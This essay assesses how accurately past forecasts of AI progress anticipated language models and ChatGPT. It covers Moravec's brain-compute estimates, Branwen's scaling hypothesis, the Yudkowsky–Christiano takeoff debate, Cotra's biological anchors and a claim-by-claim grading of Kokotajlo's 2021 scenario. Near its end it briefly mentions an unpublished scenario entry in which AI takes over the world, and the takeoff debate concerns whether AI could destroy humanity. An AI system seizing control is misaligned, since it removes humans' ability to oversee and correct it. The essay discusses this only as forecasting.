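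Todd included his own forecasts. He had expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July, so the forecasters had misjudged customer demand as well as technology. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total employment or economic growth by then.

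In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in math, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 researchers again put this about 30 years away. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. The researchers' answers look much like the pattern Alexander suspected in 2022, in which people give the same number of years as long as a problem feels equally hard.

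People who volunteer striking predictions, by contrast, tend to expect too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* checked published forecasts for that year and found that most had overestimated what AI would be able to do, partly because people who expect little seldom publish a prediction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario of very rapid AI development. By July 2026 they had raised that figure to about 75%.

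Whether forecasters seem too cautious or too bold depends partly on who picked them. Organizers who recruit a broad group mostly get forecasts that underestimate the pace of progress, while a collection of famous predictions contains more that overestimate it.

Todd blamed one of his errors on misreading low scores. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the trend may be closer to a doubling than to the steady two-point gain people naturally expect. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had mostly avoided this mistake. They expected MATH scores to nearly double in the first year and to keep accelerating until 2025, a forecast Steinhardt thought was too bold.

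## Essays and models that forecast language AI

Essayists choose their own questions, so they can describe futures that no survey covered. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studied long-term risks from AI, predicted that companies would fine-tune big language models into chatbots in 2022 and that the hype would be "insane" by 2023. Some writers who looked at much the same evidence expected general AI by 2023, and others expected very little progress.

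### Brain-sized computers by the 2020s

The oldest forecast that still looks good came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have as much computing power as a human brain in the 2020s. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it computes. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

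10⁶ × 10 × 100 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

He then extended a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 had bought since 1900. The hardware forecast was about right. By the early 2020s, graphics cards at around that price could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

But this was his fourth try. In Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he set out how his estimates had changed.

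| When he made it | Brain's computing speed (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked microprocessors, built with an effort like the Apollo program | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | about 10¹² | a supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

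Moravec's date was better than the economic reasoning behind it. He wrote in 1998 that supercomputers would be fast enough within a decade, but that nobody would use them to develop AI: "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human"? He thought AI would have to wait until the hardware cost less than a person. But OpenAI spent about $5 million on GPT-3's final training run, because a company can train a model once and then serve it to millions of people. Moravec knew about this advantage but didn't use it when he worked out the date. His 1998 paper describes factory supercomputers that train robots' software, which the maker then copies into every robot.

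The economist Robin Hanson identified the weak point at the time. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), he asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one anyone had. If it depended on the typical researcher's, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. OpenAI later did something like the first step, giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

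Matching the brain's speed also didn't produce a human-level mind. GPT-3's training would take a century on a machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, yet GPT-3 still couldn't reliably keep track of everyday objects. Moravec expected robots to come first, gaining abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them, but language models learned to write essays before robots could do housework.

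The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the same kind of chart. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match the brain and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020, which was about 100 times too optimistic. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. ChatGPT came out seven years before then, so his Turing test forecast has held up better than the hardware forecast he partly based it on.

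### What "The Bitter Lesson" left open

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that exploit computing power, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten programs with human knowledge built in. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He expected this pattern to continue because computing keeps getting cheaper.

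A reader of Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" could have correctly predicted that a simple network trained on lots of text would beat systems that linguists had carefully designed. But the essay didn't mention GPT-2 or give a date or amount of compute. Its argument would still have held if language models had stopped improving and the next advance had come from game-playing programs. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether language models were an example of the lesson.

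A correct general idea can also come years too early to be useful. In May 2022 Gwern Branwen reread old papers and found that some were "onto the right things", such as training one model on several kinds of data, but that researchers had lacked the data and compute to make these ideas work.

### "The Scaling Hypothesis"

Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains why predicting text might be enough to produce intelligence. He measures a model's error in bits per character, a version of the loss that uses base-2 logarithms. He argues that to keep lowering its error, the model has to learn harder things.

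| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing |
| about 5 | how common each letter is, and where spaces go |
| 3 to 4 | spelling and punctuation |
| just under 3 | which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | how to write sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | how to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | as much as a person, judging by how well people predict text |

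The later improvements in prediction look tiny. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would score less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guessed, though any reader would notice the difference. Branwen argued that the last small improvements require most of what people call reasoning, because they come from rare cases such as keeping track of who is dead or what a schemer at a dinner party wants. A model that always predicted text as well as a person would have to handle all such cases.

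He admitted that this argument had never convinced him. It proved that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but not that anyone could build one. Building one might require more text than existed, or an impossibly large model. GPT-3 changed his mind because it worked at a price a company could pay.

It also surprised him. He had expected a model of around 100 billion parameters, and he thought that Meena and other recent models showed the scaling curves starting to bend. He asked himself whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He knew Kaplan's scaling laws and had followed GPT-2 closely, so his surprise is good evidence that the curves alone weren't enough for an informed reader to predict these abilities. Finnveden's benchmark curves filled some of this gap later in 2020.

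Branwen understated his case in one calculation by mixing units. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In GPT-3's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only 25%. He then calculated that another 1,000-fold increase in compute would cut the loss by almost 30%, and asked what that might bring if a 50% fall had brought GPT-3. With the units corrected, that next fall would be slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

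His forecasts were mostly about direction. He expected models to use 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute but gave no deadline. Grok-3 passed the top of that range in 2025. He also guessed from the graphs that models would solve a hard set of pronoun questions by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. After the Chinchilla correction, parameter counts were no longer a good way to state such a forecast.

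He was wrong about how competitors would respond to GPT-3. He thought few organizations would change their approach because of it, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and that Google and DeepMind didn't believe in scaling strongly enough. By the end of 2021, several companies had built models at least as large as GPT-3.

### Branwen's forecast six months before ChatGPT

In May 2022, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reviewed the two years since GPT-3 and predicted the next two. He later graded his predictions in brackets. He expected InstructGPT and OpenAI's coding models to keep improving, and $10 million training runs to become ordinary. Because of Chinchilla, he also thought PaLM's 540 billion parameters would be the peak for models that use every parameter on every token. This looks right based on the sizes developers have disclosed. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released two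 years later, had 405 billion parameters.

He also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let users work with their models directly. They would use the models behind the scenes, for instance in search, while startups produced the striking applications. This describes Google's behavior up to the end of 2022 quite well. But ChatGPT frightened the big companies into releasing their own chatbots, and Branwen calls this forecast "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay.

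He doesn't feel bad about it. He thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI realized how popular a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be, partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. It might have taken GPT-4, or a later chatbot with a more appealing personality, to convince them. He had also predicted at least one big surprise, and now says it was ChatGPT, but a forecast that general can hardly fail.

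### Did GPT-3 continue a trend or break one?

Branwen's question about which abilities come with which loss was also central to a long debate in late 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. They mainly argued about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected gradual change, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a sudden change about a one-in-three chance.

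In the transcript, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He said it handled a huge range of text but lacked some deeper ability that even chimpanzees have. He thought people might later see it as an early sign of something bigger, but that it wasn't changing society because it was below the necessary threshold.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper, but everything changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Although the growth rate is constant, nobody living through it would call the result gradual.

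In the online discussion that followed, one participant plotted scores on the Penn Treebank word-prediction test. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, so he thought it had been fairly predictable. Branwen answered that nobody could have used the graph to predict when a model would learn from examples in its prompt, write programs or support a business. Christiano thought GPT-3's main lesson was that the trends had continued despite pessimists' weak arguments that they would break. He offered to predict revenue or any benchmark people were measuring. Yudkowsky said those weren't what mattered to him.

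GPT-3's loss was on trend, but its skill at arithmetic jumped by the usual scoring, and nobody had published a forecast of that. Those who called GPT-3 predictable and those who called it a surprise were both right, because they were measuring different things.

ChatGPT partly supported both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Christiano had argued that a slightly worse version normally comes before any powerful technology, and InstructGPT came ten months before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had objected that a forerunner with 95% of the technology often has less than 10% of the impact. He asked where the company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. InstructGPT had most of ChatGPT's technology but far fewer than a tenth of its users. However, the two were arguing about the whole economy and the survival of humanity, and neither predicted a popular chatbot.

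Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could put numbers on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both estimates were too low, Christiano's more so.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, was the most detailed attempt of the period to turn compute trends into dates. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model compares two quantities in each future year:

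compute a developer can afford = spending × FLOP per dollar

compute needed = amount needed with 2020 methods ÷ savings from better methods

Cotra's forecast date is the year when the computation available for a training run, adjusted for better methods, reaches the amount needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She could extrapolate the available computation from trends in hardware prices, budgets and methods. The amount needed was harder to estimate, so she used biology to bound it. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then the first 30 years of a human life, about 10⁹ seconds, take about 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, she estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Her other estimates lay in between and mostly used scaling results to calculate how long a network as powerful as a brain would need to train. She weighted the estimates and got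 a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

Spending and efficiency grow so fast that even huge errors in the estimated compute requirement change the forecast date fairly little. Suppose spending doubles every two years, while FLOP per dollar and the savings from better methods each double every 2.5 years. The gap between available and required compute then shrinks tenfold about every two and a half years, so needing 1,000 times more compute delays the result by less than eight years. This is a strength of the approach, as long as the growth continues and compute is what's missing.

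But the model implies almost nothing about ChatGPT, because it forecasts when AI will reach a single milestone and doesn't describe what AI can do before then. GPT-3.5's estimated training compute, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is slightly above the human-lifetime figure, to which Cotra gave little weight. Her median date of 2050 is consistent with a popular chatbot either appearing or not appearing in 2022. Someone who wanted to predict products could use her forecasts for prices and methods, but had to work out separately what the products would be.

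### Scoring "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *What 2026 looks like*, published on 6 August 2021, Kokotajlo took Cotra's trends for cheaper compute and better methods, assumed they would go about 50% faster in the near term, and wrote a story based on them. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, treated it as fact, wrote 2023, and continued up to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had mostly asked what the obvious next step was with existing technology. For instance, a model that predicts text well can become one that writes it, and then one that writes notes to itself while it works.

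The table scores the main claims for the two years around ChatGPT's release.

| Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3 is obsolete | Partly right; newer versions had replaced the original, but he later said he had expected better ones by December |
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models trained on images and video too | Mostly wrong; PaLM and GPT-3.5 handled only text |
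| 2022 | Developers fine-tune models to answer questions and chat | Right |
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals think they are shallow | Right |
| 2022 | Chatbots aren't very useful, but people pay for the fun | Mostly wrong; ChatGPT was free, and people used it for essays and code |
| 2022 | Libraries appear for combining prompts into larger programs | Right; LangChain came out in October |
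| 2022 | People dream of assistants that shop and build websites, but the apps barely work | Right |
| 2022 | The new models make GPT-3 look like GPT-1 | Wrong |
| 2022 | Hype is building | Right |
| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and handle images | Unclear; OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size |
| 2023 | Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a year | Too high; about $40 million for GPT-4, by Cottier and colleagues' method |
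| 2023 | Scaling up further looks hard | Partly right; a much larger model came in early 2025 |
| 2023 | Hype is "insane", and people argue about whether models have common sense | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2023 | Investors fund many new apps, most of which don't work yet | Right |
| 2023 | Almost half the AI risk community expects a point of no return by 2030 | Unclear |
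| 2023 | Safety researchers start a big project to automate the study of what happens inside networks | Right; OpenAI had GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons in May |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars and drone delivery don't look close | Mostly right, though San Francisco had driverless taxis |

That makes ten of the eighteen right or mostly right, four wrong and four in between. He was most accurate about how developers would adapt the models and how people would react to them, the subjects that trend lines cover worst. His errors for 2022 mostly came from expecting the technology to advance faster than it did.

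Other graders have been kinder. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) counted seven of nine claims for 2022 as fully right, five of ten for 2023, and seven of sixteen for 2024. (The original table has wrong totals for two columns, but its rows are correct.) The grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The count also depends on how the grader divided the text into claims, since "the hype is building" counts as much as a claim about revenue. Taking difficulty into account, the grader was most impressed by the revenue forecast and by a claim that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵.

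Graders can reach different verdicts on Kokotajlo's prediction about training costs. Collier credits him with predicting costs above $100 million and enough revenue to cover them, citing OpenAI's annualized revenue of more than $2 billion at the end of 2023. The revenue claim was right for GPT-4's training run, whether it cost $40 million or more than $100 million, but not for OpenAI's total costs.

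Kokotajlo's predictions for the later years were less accurate. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He expected the US and China to battle over chips in 2024, but the US restricted exports in 2022. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but Meta's Cicero played about that well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was a machine. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into rival political territories by 2026, and told Collier that he had "basically missed this". But two of his later predictions look good. He wrote that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them run longer before they answered, and that AI assistants would finally work in 2026.

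He underestimated how quickly the public would take up chatbots. His entry for 2024 says that most people who like chatbots already use one and that growth has slowed, and he doesn't predict hundreds of millions of regular users, mostly seeking help with tasks, until 2026. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in early 2023. Shortly before its release, he had begun to doubt the chatbot part of his forecast, but he later said ChatGPT's reception had put things "basically on trend".

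Kokotajlo's scenario predicted a usable assistant of a sort at about the right time, but not its sudden popularity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed several exceptions. Alexander was introducing a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo, so he had a reason to be generous.

### Forecasts that expected too much, or too little

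In 2020 another writer looked at GPT-3 and predicted on Facebook that artificial general intelligence was one to three years away. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* describes the reasoning, which was close to Branwen's. People kept announcing that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and then someone found a prompt that made it work. Predicting text includes predicting academic research and logical arguments, so a model that predicted text better than people might be generally intelligent. The writer also assumed that better network designs would soon arrive.

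They mostly didn't, and by 2023 the writer thought the idea was right but the timing wrong. The review adds that if an ability is hard to get out of a model, most people will reasonably conclude that it isn't there. GPT-3, for example, could already do most of what ChatGPT did, but only for people good at writing prompts.

Smaller forecasts were also too early. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* gives a C-minus to the prediction that, by the end of 2023, people with almost no coding knowledge would be getting well-paid programming jobs and posting about it. This happened a few years later than predicted.

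Some informed people instead expected too little of larger models. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from late 2021, accepted that loss would keep falling but said that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. It predicted that they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". Language models have since solved open research problems in mathematics, so this was wrong, though it was still defensible in November 2022.

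People have made overconfident predictions about AI since the field began. In a historical study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which actually took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass human scientists by about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994.

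But people also exaggerate the old failures. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the reporter had made up the quote. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

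### Separating skill from luck

Anyone who remembers only Kokotajlo will overrate how foreseeable ChatGPT was. Suppose 100 people each write a confident story about the next few years of AI, and each story has a 2% chance of roughly matching events by luck. The chance that at least one of them matches is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Out of 100 stories about the future, readers will find the one that came true and forget the other 99. The stories that survive also aren't a random sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

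People also quote forecasters selectively. Kokotajlo named Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, as one of those who had been most right, for saying in the 2000s that general AI would come in the late 2020s. But at the end of 2011, as quoted in *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and to solve simple new problems. At the end of 2019 no single system did all of that, and GPT-2 had only the language ability.

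Two independent successful forecasts are much stronger evidence of skill than one. Suppose one writer in ten is skilled and gets a forecast right half the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. The chance that a writer is skilled is 53% after one success and 92% after two independent ones. The claims in a single scenario don't count as independent, because many of them follow from one assumption. For example, if language models keep improving and attract money, then the hype, the startups and the revenue are all likely.

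Kokotajlo has done less well so far on his second test, the "AI 2027" scenario, because progress in 2025 was slower than he and his colleagues had described. Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated that no leading company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. So Kokotajlo may be good at predicting what developers will try next but tend to expect it too soon, which would also fit his errors for 2022.

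The reasoning behind a forecast also helps separate skill from luck. Moravec was right about when the hardware would arrive but wrong about who would pay for it, so he deserves less credit for predicting when AI would arrive. Kokotajlo's story got the mechanism right, from fine-tuning to chatbots to assistants, and its wording is public, unlike that of Amodei's memo. Kokotajlo concedes that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He also says that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story sounded about right when he wrote it, which suggests that part of his advantage was knowing whose opinions to take seriously.

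The best way to judge Kokotajlo's accuracy would be to compare his story with others from 2021 that made as many specific claims. He invited critics to produce one, but few people had written anything similar, so nobody can say how far above average he was.

His own story is also unfinished. In a later comment, he said that he had drafted an entry for 2027 but never published it, and that he wanted it on the record that the entry ends with AI taking over the world.
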